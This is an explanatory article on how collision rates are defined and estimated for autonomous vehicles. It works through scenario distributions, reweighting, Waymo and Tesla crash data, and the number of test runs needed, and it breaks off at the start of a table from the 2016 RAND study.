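# Collision rate as a measure of autonomous vehicle safety, and its limits

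## What a collision rate measures

An autonomous vehicle's collision rate is its number of collisions divided by its exposure, the amount of driving in which it could have had one. "Autonomous vehicle" here means a car that does all of the driving without supervision, on the roads and in the conditions its maker designed it for. Regulators and makers use the rate much as they use accident statistics for human drivers, to judge whether the driving is safe enough and whether one driver is safer than another.

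On public roads, exposure is the distance driven, and the collision rate is the number of collisions per mile or per million miles. In a simulator or on a test track, exposure is the number of test runs, and the rate is the fraction of runs that end in a collision. Both are called collision rates, but converting one into the other requires knowing how many test situations a mile of real driving contains.

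### Collisions per mile

On the road, a collision rate is the number of crashes divided by the miles driven. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, studied the robotaxi company Waymo. It counted 64 crashes of the kind a person would typically report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million miles in the same study, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

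A collision rate depends on which crashes are counted. Across all the companies in the federal crash reports, IIHS judged that only 22% of 736 public-road crashes with the automation engaged were serious enough for a police report, so counting every crash would give a much higher rate than counting only those. Waymo publishes several rates. Over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, it had 0.67 crashes per million miles in which anyone reported an injury, and 0.29 in which an airbag went off in any of the vehicles. Both rates include crashes that the other driver caused.

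A collision rate divides crashes by miles driven, but the mileage is often unavailable. American companies must report their crashes but not their miles, and of the operators in the IIHS study, only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, but could not compute a rate for either company. *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a 2026 paper on automated driving systems (ADS), avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types. This comparison can show that a fleet has an unusual share of turning crashes, for example, but not how often the fleet crashes.

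### Collisions per run

Testers can measure a per-mile collision rate only once a vehicle is on the road, where it puts other people at risk. They therefore also test vehicles in situations they design, mostly in simulation.

A scenario is a traffic situation, specified by its starting state and by how the other road users behave. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tested vehicle following another car in a single lane. The starting state is three numbers, the gap and the two speeds. The lead car's behaviour adds one acceleration value per time step, so a ten-second scenario with 0.2-second steps takes 53 numbers in total. The scenario doesn't specify what the tested vehicle does after the start, because that is what the tester wants to find out. A run is one execution of a scenario with the tested vehicle.

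In that version the tester fixes the other road users' actions in advance. The tester can instead let them choose their actions during the run, following a rule called the testing policy, which can greatly change the collision rate. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained a driving program in simulation and tested it in nine-second scenarios built from recorded traffic. The collision rate was 0.2% when copies of the same program drove every other vehicle, and 2.0% when the other road users retraced their recorded human paths. Some of that tenfold gap is an artefact of replay, because a replayed car cannot brake for a vehicle that has stopped somewhere unexpected, and will drive into it from behind. The rate of collisions that the tested vehicle itself caused was 0.7%. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable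 Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, criticise replay more generally because the traffic no longer responds as real traffic would once the tested vehicle departs from the recording.

The tester must also decide which scenarios to run and how often. The scenario distribution gives the probability of each scenario, on the road or in the test. A naturalistic distribution describes ordinary traffic and is estimated from recorded driving. The scenarios are limited to the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and traffic in which the maker says the vehicle can drive. Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling* that the domain a designer specifies may differ from the one in which the product stays safe.

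Most of this work is black-box testing, in which the tester observes what the vehicle does without access to its software or models. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) also applies the term to systems that are open to inspection but too complex to reason about, so a neural network with millions of parameters can be a black box even to the engineers who trained it. Black-box testing is also practical for outside assessors. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a third-party testing programme that needs no knowledge of how the vehicle works inside.

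With these terms in place, the collision rate per run has an exact definition:

P(D) = ∫ P(x) · 1{collision in x} dx

x is one complete scenario, including its starting state and everything the other road users do. 1{collision in x} equals one if the vehicle collides in that scenario and zero if it does not. P(x) is the probability of the scenario (strictly a density, since gaps and speeds vary continuously), so a common scenario weighs more than a rare one. The integral adds up the weighted ones and zeros over all the scenarios considered. D is the set of scenarios in which the vehicle collides, and P(D) is the probability that a scenario drawn from the distribution is in that set. Zhou and colleagues use a slightly broader indicator, which equals one when the time to collision (the seconds left before contact if both vehicles hold their present speeds) is at or below a chosen threshold.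 With a threshold of zero, it counts only actual collisions.

This integral can't be calculated analytically for a black box. But it is an average of ones and zeros, so it can be estimated by drawing scenarios with the probabilities P(x), running them, and taking the fraction that end in a collision. Three collisions in 200,000 runs would give an estimate of 1.5 per 100,000.

The formula rests on two assumptions that hold only roughly in real testing. One is that a scenario always ends the same way. Driving software built on deep learning can behave differently on two runs of the same scenario, so Liu and colleagues replace the one or zero with the probability of a crash given x, and average those probabilities. A probability is also needed when scenarios are labeled coarsely, because a label such as "hard braking ahead" covers many distinct scenarios, some of which end in a collision and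 most of which do not.

The tester must also know P(x). Liu and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both write it as the probability of the starting state times the probability of each successive action given the traffic at that moment. The action probabilities come from recorded driving, which contains very few crashes. To compensate, Liu and colleagues give each simulated driver a small chance of overlooking one of its six nearest neighbours for a while, and tune these chances until the simulated crash types match real accident statistics. This is sensible, but it makes the rate depend partly on a model of human error, and any mistake in P(x) causes an error in P(D).

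*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) estimates the probability that a measure of safety falls below a threshold under standard traffic conditions, rather than giving a yes-or-no verdict on whether the vehicle is safe in every scenario. The reason is that correct behavior can be hard to define. For example, a vehicle might run a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it, with no further incident. Whether that was correct depends on how much it endangered people nearby and on which exceptions the rule-writer thought of.

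*CCFM* (2026) presents a method for generating dangerous scenarios and uses the collision rate to evaluate that method. It defines the rate as above, as the fraction of simulations that end in a collision, but a high rate counts as success because the goal is to generate dangerous scenarios. Such a rate does not measure how often the vehicle would collide in ordinary traffic.

### An example with two vehicles

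Suppose two vehicles, A and B, drive in the same traffic. Of every 100,000 encounters with other road users, 99,000 are ordinary following, 990 involve the car ahead braking hard, and 10 involve another car cutting in close in front. Neither vehicle collides in ordinary following. The table gives each vehicle's chance of a collision in each kind of encounter and the number of collisions that result.

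| Encounter | Share | Collision probability, A | Collision probability, B | A's collisions per 100,000 encounters | B's collisions per 100,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary following | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard braking ahead | 0.0099 | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Close cut-in | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| All encounters | 1 | | | 1.49 | 2.20 |

With only three kinds of encounter, the integral shrinks to a sum of three products, share times collision probability:

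A: 0.99 × 0 + 0.0099 × 0.001 + 0.0001 × 0.05 = 0.0000149

B: 0.99 × 0 + 0.0099 × 0.0002 + 0.0001 × 0.2 = 0.0000220

A has 1.49 collisions per 100,000 encounters and B has 2.20. Comparing either figure with a road statistic requires knowing how often encounters occur. A would have 14.9 collisions in a million miles if it had one encounter per mile, but 1.49 if it had one every ten miles.

The example gives both vehicles the same shares of encounters. In practice, as Liu and colleagues stress, a vehicle's own driving partly determines which encounters it has. A vehicle that lingers in another driver's blind spot, for instance, will have more cut-ins. A collision rate measured in traffic that reacts to the vehicle therefore reflects both how its driving affects the encounters it has and how well it handles them.

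### What the average keeps and what it loses

A collision rate is the average frequency of one kind of event for one vehicle in one environment. It is the right number for predicting how many collisions a fleet will have. Multiplying the rate by ten million encounters gives 149 expected collisions for a fleet of A and 220 for a fleet of B. These predictions hold only for the same software in the same traffic. For example, Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is an average over cities whose rates range from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles.

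A collision rate doesn't show which situations lead to collisions. B collides a fifth as often as A when the car ahead brakes hard and four times as often when somebody cuts in, but neither fact can be recovered from the overall rates of 1.49 and 2.20. The engineers responsible for the two vehicles have different problems to fix. About two thirds of A's collisions come from hard braking, while nine in ten of B's come from cut-ins, which make up one encounter in 10,000. A's lower rate also depends on how often cut-ins occur, and a different mix of traffic can reverse the ranking. Vehicles that fail in different situations can also have the same rate. A third vehicle that handled every cut-in and every hard stop perfectly, but ran into the car ahead in 1.5 of every 100,000 ordinary following encounters, would have practically the same rate as A, though most people would find it more alarming.

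A fleet's average collision rate combines different types of crash. The injury crashes behind Waymo's average include 88 front-to-rear collisions with another vehicle and 15 collisions with another vehicle at an intersection. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026), a study of injury severity in automated vehicle crashes, recommends for this reason that safety oversight move from counting events towards monitoring by scenario, and that crash records include what each vehicle was doing, the speed limit and the lighting.

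The rate also counts minor and severe collisions equally. In 41% of the collisions that Waymo reported, every vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile per hour. Severity has to be measured separately, for example by the relative speed at impact, which *CCFM* reports alongside its collision rate.

### Three aims of testing

A tester may want to estimate how often a vehicle fails, or only to find failures. The second aim is called falsification, a search for scenarios in which the vehicle fails, regardless of how common they are. It suits developers, who can fix what they find, but *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that such searches tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest unexplored. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023)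 argues for estimating the frequency instead, since a tester who does this well also finds failures along the way and can identify the most likely ones. Weng and colleagues object that neither a collection of failures nor a failure rate shows which states are likely to lead to failure. They prefer to map where the vehicle is safe by looking for a safe set, a set of collision-free states that the vehicle does not leave once inside. For vehicle B, a falsification search would very probably find a close cut-in, because one in five of them ends in a collision. A frequency estimate would be 2.20 per 100,000. A map would have to show at what gaps and closing speeds B can no longer handle a cut-in, which cannot be read from either the 2.20 or the 0.2 in the table.

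## Choosing the scenarios, and how the choice changes the rate

A collision rate depends on both the vehicle and the distribution of scenarios it encounters, so changing the distribution changes the rate even when the software stays the same. The change can be large enough to reverse which of two vehicles has the lower rate.

### The same two vehicles in different traffic

In the example from the previous section, vehicle A collides in 0.1% of hard-braking encounters and 5% of close cut-ins. Vehicle B collides in 0.02% of hard-braking encounters and 20% of close cut-ins. Ten of every 100,000 encounters are close cut-ins, and A has the lower collision rate.

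Now suppose that cut-ins are ten times rarer, so that only one encounter in 100,000 is a cut-in and ordinary following takes up the difference:

A: 0.0099 × 0.001 + 0.00001 × 0.05 = 0.0000104

B: 0.0099 × 0.0002 + 0.00001 × 0.2 = 0.0000040

B's rate is now less than half of A's. If a tester ignored the traffic shares and ran the three kinds of encounter equally often, A would collide in (0 + 0.001 + 0.05) / 3 = 1.7% of runs, and B in 6.7%.

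| Scenario distribution | A's collisions per 100,000 | B's collisions per 100,000 | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original traffic | 1.49 | 2.20 | A |
| Cut-ins ten times rarer | 1.04 | 0.40 | B |
| Three kinds tested equally often | 1,700 | 6,670 | A |

All six rates are correct. A's rate in the equal test is more than a thousand times its rate in the original traffic, though A drives the same way in both.

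The difference between the two rates is the sum, over the kinds of encounter, of share × (A's collision probability − B's collision probability). A's collision probability is 0.0008 higher than B's in a hard-braking encounter and 0.15 lower in a cut-in, so A has the lower rate when there are fewer than 0.15 / 0.0008 = 187.5 hard-braking encounters per cut-in. The original traffic has 99 per cut-in, so A has the lower rate there, while the traffic with rarer cut-ins has 990, so B does.

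A reversal is possible only if each vehicle does worse than the other in some kind of encounter. If A were at least as good as B in every kind, no term in the sum would favour B, so no mix of encounters could put B ahead. This holds only if the kinds are narrow enough. "Close cut-in" covers many gaps and speeds, and a vehicle that does better on average over all cut-ins may still do worse at the tightest ones.

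It also holds only if both vehicles face the same distribution. Suppose the maker of A releases a new version that is a fifth less likely to collide in every kind of encounter, and tests it in a district with three times as many cut-ins. The new version's rate is 0.0099 × 0.0008 + 0.0003 × 0.04, or 1.99 collisions per 100,000 encounters. This is higher than the old version's rate of 1.49 in the old district, even though the new software is better.

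Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, found that changing the scenarios reversed the ranking of two driving models in simulation. They built 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator widely used in research. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic. One contains a situation from the standard CARLA set, and the other changes one thing about that situation, for example by replacing a pedestrian with an animal. On the familiar routes, PlanT 2.0 succeeded 85.0% of the time and TransFuser++ 78.5%. On the changed routes, PlanT 2.0 succeeded 58.0% of the time and TransFuser++ 61.1%.

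The same arithmetic applies to these success rates as to collision rates. PlanT leads by 6.5 points on familiar routes and trails by 3.1 on changed ones, so it stays ahead overall until changed routes make up about 68% of the test. Surprises are far less common than that in ordinary driving, so PlanT would probably keep its lead there if the familiar routes represent ordinary driving well. The simulator also gives PlanT the exact positions of the objects around it, an advantage no real car has.

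### Recorded traffic

The most direct choice is to draw scenarios from recorded traffic, at the frequencies found in the recordings. This gives the only rate that predicts collisions on the road without adjustment. Liu and colleagues therefore separate this kind of test from tests on predefined scenarios in their proposed programme. The recorded-traffic test mainly measures the crash rate within the operational design domain, along with the types and severity of the crashes. It may also expose failures that nobody thought to include in a predefined test.

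The prediction covers only the traffic that the recordings represent, so a rate from dry suburban roads applies only to dry suburban roads. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), a paper on how to measure AI systems already in use, argues that the operating conditions are part of the claim, and that extending the claim to other conditions takes new evidence.

Estimating the shares of rare encounters takes a great deal of recorded driving, which Zhou and colleagues describe as difficult and expensive to collect. In the example, a recording of 100,000 encounters would contain ten close cut-ins on average, but about one such recording in fifteen would contain five or fewer by chance. A tester who took the cut-in share from one of those would conclude that B is the safer vehicle, because B ranks as safer when the share is below about 5.3 per 100,000. More simulated runs would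 not correct this, because the error is in the estimated shares.

### Fixed catalogues

A tester can instead run every vehicle through the same list of situations. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, is a familiar template for such lists. *LaWanle* (2026) cites tests in this style, in which the vehicle meets a stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicle. The driving models UniAD and VAD collided in 89% and 93% of the runs, respectively.

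Those figures show that both models usually fail in these situations, which is a serious finding however rare the situations are. They do not mean that the models would crash on nine drives out of ten, because every run starts shortly before a likely collision, and *LaWanle* notes that the events are harder than everyday driving. A catalogue is good for setting a minimum standard and for comparing two versions of the same software, because the scenarios stay constant between tests. Its collision rate depends on how many easy and hard scenarios its designers included, so rates from different catalogues are not comparable.

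Developers can also prepare their systems for a catalogue of scenarios they know in advance. Gerstenecker and colleagues object that CARLA benchmarks usually test models on the scenarios they trained on, so a good result may reflect memory. In their most extreme test, a wall blocks the road, usually with a full-size picture of a road printed on it. On a scale that combines success with a general driving score, the four strongest models scored close to 100 on the matching familiar routes, but all four scored zero with the wall in place.

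### Generated critical scenarios

Ordinary runs contain so few collisions that testers often generate dangerous scenarios on purpose. *SafeBench* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2022), an early benchmark of this kind, shows how much this can raise the collision rate. Its scenarios are based on eight situations that commonly precede crashes, taken from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), with ten routes in CARLA for each. Four algorithms produced 3,140 scenarios by varying details such as a cyclist's starting position or another car's path, mostly by searching for values that cause a collision.

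Xu and colleagues then ran four driving programs through all the scenarios and kept the 2,352 in which at least two of the four crashed. This selection raised the collision rate from 49–73%, depending on the algorithm that generated the scenarios, to 77–81%. For one algorithm's version of an obstacle in a turn, the rate rose from 14% to 92% because the selection kept only 13% of the scenarios.

The ranking of the four programs also changed between the ordinary and critical scenarios. Xu and colleagues gave each program an overall score, a weighted sum of ten measures, including the collision rate. The program trained with the SAC method had the best score on the ordinary scenarios (0.833) and the worst on the critical ones (0.497). One trained with the PPO method came third on the ordinary scenarios (0.819) and first on the critical ones (0.622).

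This is weaker evidence of a reversal than it looks. SAC's lead on the ordinary scenarios was only 0.014. Also, some of the generating algorithms needed a stand-in driving program to search against, and that stand-in was trained with SAC. Part of the SAC program's poor result may therefore come from being tested on some scenarios designed to defeat a similar program.

These rates are useful for comparing generators and for checking whether a software change fixes a known failure, but like the rate in *CCFM*, they do not predict crashes on the road. Comparing vehicles by these rates is fair only if the scenarios were not built or selected to make one particular vehicle crash.

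Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025), in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, started from written hazard descriptions instead. A language model turned the descriptions into simulation code, and CARLA's built-in autopilot drove the test vehicle. The test vehicle collided in 127 of 1,024 runs (12.4%). The rate was 7.4% (38 of 512) in scenarios with another vehicle, such as a sudden stop or an aggressive cut-in, and 17.4% (89 of 512) in scenarios with a pedestrian or a cyclist.

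The overall rate of 12.4% is the midpoint of the two category rates because Chandra Shekar and Arab ran each category equally often. The same autopilot would have had an overall rate of 8.4% if one run in ten had involved a pedestrian or cyclist, and 16.4% if nine in ten had. The category rates are therefore more informative than the total, but they should also be read with some caution. The paper describes scenario S1 first as a lead vehicle stopping suddenly and later as a pedestrian crossing, which leaves some doubt about which runs belong to which category.

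### Uniform sampling

Uniform sampling gives every scenario within chosen limits the same weight, so it covers unusual combinations as thoroughly as common ones. It needs no traffic data, which suits testers who want to explore a vehicle's behaviour but have no reliable estimate of how common each scenario is. Zhou and colleagues use it for a separate measure, the share of a bounded scenario space that is dangerous, which a later section describes.

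When a uniform rate is used to estimate crash frequency, the estimate depends on decisions that have nothing to do with driving. In the equal test above, A collided in 1.7% of runs and B in 6.7%. If the tester lists cut-ins from the left and right as separate kinds, there are four kinds instead of three. With the same collision probability on both sides, A's rate becomes 2.5% and B's 10.0%. The range chosen for a continuous quantity also affects the rate. A uniform choice of gaps up to 50 metres includes proportionally more short gaps than one up to 100 metres, so the collision rate will usually be higher.

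Coverage figures can also overstate how much was tested. Chandra Shekar and Arab divided vehicle speed, pedestrian or cyclist speed, angle of approach, distance and timing into 7, 5, 8, 9 and 6 intervals, and reported 100% coverage because their runs touched every interval. But the intervals form 15,120 combinations, and 1,024 runs can reach at most 7% of them. They also reported testing 87% of the combinations they considered critical. That figure is more useful, but it depends on their judgement of what is critical.

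### Reweighting by scenario type

A tester can convert results from one distribution to another by keeping the results for each scenario type separate:

collision rate on the road = q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + … + qₙrₙ

Here rᵢ is the fraction of test runs of type i that end in a collision, and qᵢ is the share of that type on the road. The shares used in the test do not appear in the formula. In the equal test, A's collision rates for the three types were 0, 0.001 and 0.05. Multiplying them by the original traffic shares of 0.99, 0.0099 and 0.0001 and adding the products gives 1.49 per 100,000 again. The same calculation gives 2.20 per 100,000 for B.

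The tester can therefore concentrate on rare types without distorting the final rate. If 30,000 runs were drawn from the original traffic, about three would be cut-ins, too few to measure how often A collides in them. Splitting the runs equally among the scenario types would give 10,000 cut-ins, in which A would collide about 500 times. Importance sampling, covered in a later section, applies the same idea to individual runs instead of whole types.

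The method needs test results for every scenario type that occurs on the road, and each type's share of real encounters. It also assumes that the test runs of each type resemble real encounters of that type. If the test's cut-ins are tighter than those of real drivers, the 0.2 for vehicle B is too high, and using the correct shares will not fix it.

Results by scenario type are often missing. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) addresses this problem for Autopilot, Tesla's earlier driver assistance system. Tesla's reports from July 2018 to March 2021 implied a 43% lower crash rate with Autopilot than without it, but did not separate freeways from other roads. Goodall took the split from a study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot, in which about 93% of Autopilot miles were on fast roads, compared with 30% of manually driven miles.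 He also used a large study of American drivers, which found 2.01 times as many crashes per mile off the freeway as on it.

With these figures, the manual miles would produce (0.30 + 0.70 × 2.01) / (0.93 + 0.07 × 2.01) = 1.59 times as many crashes per mile as the Autopilot miles, even if the two drove equally well. Autopilot's apparent crash rate was 0.57 of the manual rate, and adjusting for this difference raises it to about 0.91 (0.57 × 1.59). Goodall found that Autopilot's adjusted rate was 10% lower than the manual rate, instead of 43% lower. This result relies on the assumption that the factor of 2.01 also holds for Teslas, with and without Autopilot.

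Scenario types can also come from the data. In *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied road tests, where nobody can choose the scenarios. They wanted to know whether a new software version was better or had just driven in easier traffic. To isolate differences in traffic, they compared weeks and regions while keeping the software version fixed.

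A neural network summarised each recorded scenario as 64 numbers, and a classifier then predicted which of two sets of recordings the scenario came from. If the two sets had the same distribution, the classifier would be right about half the time. It was right 53.3% of the time for different weeks in one region, and 66.5% for different regions in the same week. Doubling the excess over 50% gives a lower bound on how far the distributions differ, which is about 0.07 for the two weeks and 0.33 for the two regions. A bound of 0.33 means that some group of scenarios has a share at least 33 percentage points larger in one region than in the other. Moving a test fleet to a new region can therefore change its results far more than testing in a different week.

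To account for weekly differences, Lu and colleagues looked for groups of similar scenarios that had become more or less common. For example, they found more U-turns after a change of test routes, and more cut-ins by large vehicles. They then multiplied each group's weight by its share in the later week divided by its share in the first week. The reweighted results from the first week came within 0.96% and 0.50% of the actual results in two later weeks.

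Reweighting removes the error caused by the changed traffic, but it can add random error by giving a few scenarios large weights. Lu and colleagues show that reweighting helps only when the squared error it removes is larger than the variance it adds. They counted moments of uncomfortable driving, as scored by a proprietary measure, not collisions. If a test has only a handful of collisions, one heavily weighted crash could dominate the result.

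### Tesla's changing road mix

Tesla publishes enough data to show on a large scale how the mix of roads affects the collision rate. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver must watch the road and take over when necessary, so the collision rates are for the software and driver together. Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) reported Tesla's headline figure, a single average of one major collision per 5.1 million miles, based on 715 major collisions in more than 3.6 billion miles.

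Tesla's *Article 39*, a dataset supporting its application for European regulatory approval, divides the results by road class. The table covers North America from January to October 2025. A major collision is one where an airbag or a similar restraint deploys. The manual miles are from Teslas with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. The bottom row adds up Tesla's counts.

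| Road class | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | Major collisions per million miles, FSD | Major collisions per million miles, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63.1% | 45.7% | 0.118 | 0.213 |
| Arterial | 10.5% | 10.0% | 0.144 | 0.459 |
| Urban collector | 22.1% | 33.0% | 0.383 | 0.760 |
| Local access | 4.3% | 11.3% | 0.597 | 0.999 |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.200 | 0.507 |

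Over all roads, the FSD rate is 61% lower than the manual rate. But drivers use FSD more on highways, where collisions are rarer with or without it. Weighting the FSD rates by the manual road mix raises the overall FSD rate from 0.200 to 0.262, which is 48% lower than the manual rate. FSD has the lower rate in all four road classes, so it would have the lower overall rate under any mix of these classes applied to both.

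Even the 48% may not be due to the software. Tesla states that the comparison does not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation, and that drivers decide when to switch FSD on. If they switch it off in heavy rain, then on every class of road a larger share of manual miles than of FSD miles will be driven in heavy rain. Dividing the data by road class cannot correct for this, and a test whose cut-ins are unlike real ones has the same problem.

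The mix of roads has also changed over time. Roads other than highways made up 31.7% of FSD miles in 2024 and 36.9% in 2025, over the same ten months of each year. The overall rate of major collisions fell by 20%, from 0.251 to 0.200 per million miles. With the 2024 road mix, it would have fallen by 26%, so the move to harder roads hid part of the improvement. All of the improvement came from roads other than highways. On highways the rate rose by 17%, though Tesla found that this change was not statistically significant.

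The non-highway share seems to have kept rising. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, puts it at 36% in the company's November 2025 report and 42% in its October 2026 report. The first figure is close to the 36.9% in the European application. At Tesla's 2025 collision rates, the rise from 36% to 42% would increase the overall rate by about 7% with no change in the software.

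Motorhead concludes that FSD has become less safe, partly from crash reports to NHTSA. In the first nine months of 2026, crashes with an airbag deployment and a Tesla driver assistance system in use rose by 186% to 414 on city roads and by 160% to 536 on highways. These are counts rather than rates, and a letter from Senator Markey's office (2026) asking NHTSA to examine Tesla's safety claims quotes the agency as saying it has not adjusted the figures for miles travelled or operational design domain. FSD mileage grew about 4.5 times between 2024 and 2025, so crash counts could rise steeply even if the crash rate fell.

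NHTSA's counts do not confirm Tesla's figures either. In Tesla's 2025 data, 63% of major collisions with FSD happened off the highway, compared with 44% in the 2026 counts that Motorhead gives. The two sources define crashes differently. Tesla counts a collision if FSD was active at any point in the five seconds before it, while NHTSA's limit is 30 seconds, according to the letter. The NHTSA counts may also include Autopilot, which drivers used mostly on highways. The letter asks NHTSA to require mileage, road type and operating conditions from every company, which would let outsiders reweight the rates.

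A comparison with American drivers in general is harder still, because federal data don't separate highways from other roads the way Tesla does. Tesla therefore estimates a national average for each road type by applying the proportions from its own manually driven cars, which assumes that the same proportions hold for American drivers as a whole.

### One safe mile in Manhattan

Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021), in *A Finite-Sampling, Operational Domain Specific, and Provably Unbiased Connected and Automated Vehicle*, give an example of a result that leaves out the distribution. A vehicle drives one mile from the Empire State Building to Times Square at 6 p.m. on a weekday, through cars, cyclists and pedestrians, without incident. A standard statistical method can calculate an upper bound on the failure rate from that mile.

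If p is the probability of a failure in one mile, the probability of a safe mile is 1 − p. After one safe mile, a tester who wants a bound with 90% confidence rules out every p that would make a safe mile less than 10% likely, which means every p above 0.9. One mile is very little driving, so the bound is weak, at 0.9 failures per mile, or 90 million per 100 million miles.

Now the vehicle drives the same mile at 3 a.m. on empty streets. The bound is again 0.9 per mile, because the calculation uses only the distance and the number of failures. But the 6 p.m. trip is better evidence that the vehicle can cope with a crowded city.

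Both bounds are valid for the conditions in which the vehicle drove. It would be a mistake to drop those conditions and treat the two results as the same finding about the vehicle. A tester can avoid this by reporting a separate bound for each set of conditions, but must then drive separate miles for each one.

Weng and colleagues conclude more broadly that calling one vehicle safer than another is mostly problematic, because the comparison has many dimensions. This applies to vehicles A and B, since each is better at something. The objection is weaker when one vehicle does at least as well in every kind of scenario, or when the buyer or regulator is concerned with a particular place. In a city with 99 hard stops for every close cut-in, A will have fewer collisions than B.

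## Working out how many miles or runs are needed

After choosing the scenarios, a tester decides how many runs to make or miles to drive. The number depends mostly on how rare collisions are. It takes about 3,000 runs without a collision to show that a vehicle collides in fewer than one run in a thousand, and about 3 million to show that it collides in fewer than one in a million.

### Testing without a collision

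The calculation is simplest when no run ends in a collision. Let p be the probability of a collision in one run. If p stays the same and the runs are independent, a vehicle gets through N runs without a collision with probability (1 − p)^N. The tester chooses a small probability β, and makes enough runs that a vehicle with rate p would have at most that chance of a clean record:

(1 − p)^N ≤ β

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln β. Because ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

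N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − p)

At 95% confidence, β is 0.05 and ln β is about −3. For a small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so N is about 3/p. The bound from one safe mile in Manhattan came from the same formula, with N = 1 and β = 0.1.

Vehicle A has 1.49 collisions per 100,000 encounters, so N is 2.996 / 0.0000149, or about 201,000. To show that a new vehicle collides less often than A, a tester therefore needs about 201,000 runs without a collision, drawn from the same traffic. On the road, the vehicle would have to drive about 201,000 miles if it has one encounter per mile, or 2 million if it has one every ten miles.

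A vehicle that only just meets the limit will nearly always fail this test. Vehicle A would average three collisions in 201,000 runs, and would have none only 5% of the time. To have an 80% chance of no collisions, a vehicle needs a collision rate about one-thirteenth of A's.

The tester must also fix N in advance. A tester who restarts the count after every collision and stops at the first 201,000 clean runs in a row will eventually pass even a bad vehicle.

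The 95% means that a vehicle at or above the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time. The probability that a vehicle which passed is below the limit is a different quantity, because it also depends on how likely the vehicle was, before the test, to be below the limit.

### Counting collisions

When collisions do occur, the tester must work out how far chance could have moved the estimated rate. The number of rare, independent events follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number of collisions is m, the probability of seeing exactly k is e^(−m) × m^k / k!.

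An exact 95% interval for m extends from the value at which k or more collisions would have a probability of 2.5% to the value at which k or fewer would. Dividing both ends by the number of runs gives an interval for the rate. The table shows the resulting intervals for vehicle A, assuming that each test produces exactly the expected number of collisions.

| Runs | Collisions | Relative standard error | 95% interval, collisions per 100,000 |
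|---|---|---|---|
| 67,000 | 1 | 100% | 0.04 to 8.30 |
| 201,000 | 3 | 58% | 0.31 to 4.35 |
| 671,000 | 10 | 32% | 0.71 to 2.74 |
| 2.0 million | 30 | 18% | 1.01 to 2.13 |
| 6.7 million | 100 | 10% | 1.21 to 1.81 |

Vehicle B's rate of 2.20 is inside A's interval until the test reaches about 2 million runs.

The relative standard error in the third column is the typical size of the chance error as a fraction of the rate. A Poisson count of about k has a standard deviation of about √k, so the relative standard error is √k / k, or 1/√k. It depends only on the number of collisions, so more runs without a collision do little to reduce it. Halving it takes four times as many collisions.

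For this reason, rare events account for most of the testing needed. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors each way, so estimating a rate to within 20% takes (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 collisions. For A's overall rate, that requires 6.4 million runs. For the part of A's rate that comes from close cut-ins, 0.5 per 100,000 runs, it requires 19 million runs in ordinary traffic. If the tester runs only close cut-ins, where A collides 5% of the time, about 1,900 runs are enough. A later section covers methods that use this.

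Waymo uses exact Poisson intervals for its published crash rates. In one example, it had 34 crashes with an airbag deployment in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million miles, with an interval of 0.33 to 0.67. The true rate could therefore be about 30% lower or 40% higher than the measured rate by chance alone.

### The RAND study

The best-known application of these formulas is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. At the time, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, with 11 crashes and no deaths. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so Google's record provided almost no information about the cars' death rate. Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles would be enough.

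They asked three questions. How far must vehicles drive without a failure to show that their failure rate is no higher than that of human drivers? How far must they drive to estimate their failure rate to within 20%? And how far must they drive to show that they are better than human drivers, if they really are 20% better? The table gives the answers, all at 95% confidence.

| Question | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
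|---|---|---|---|
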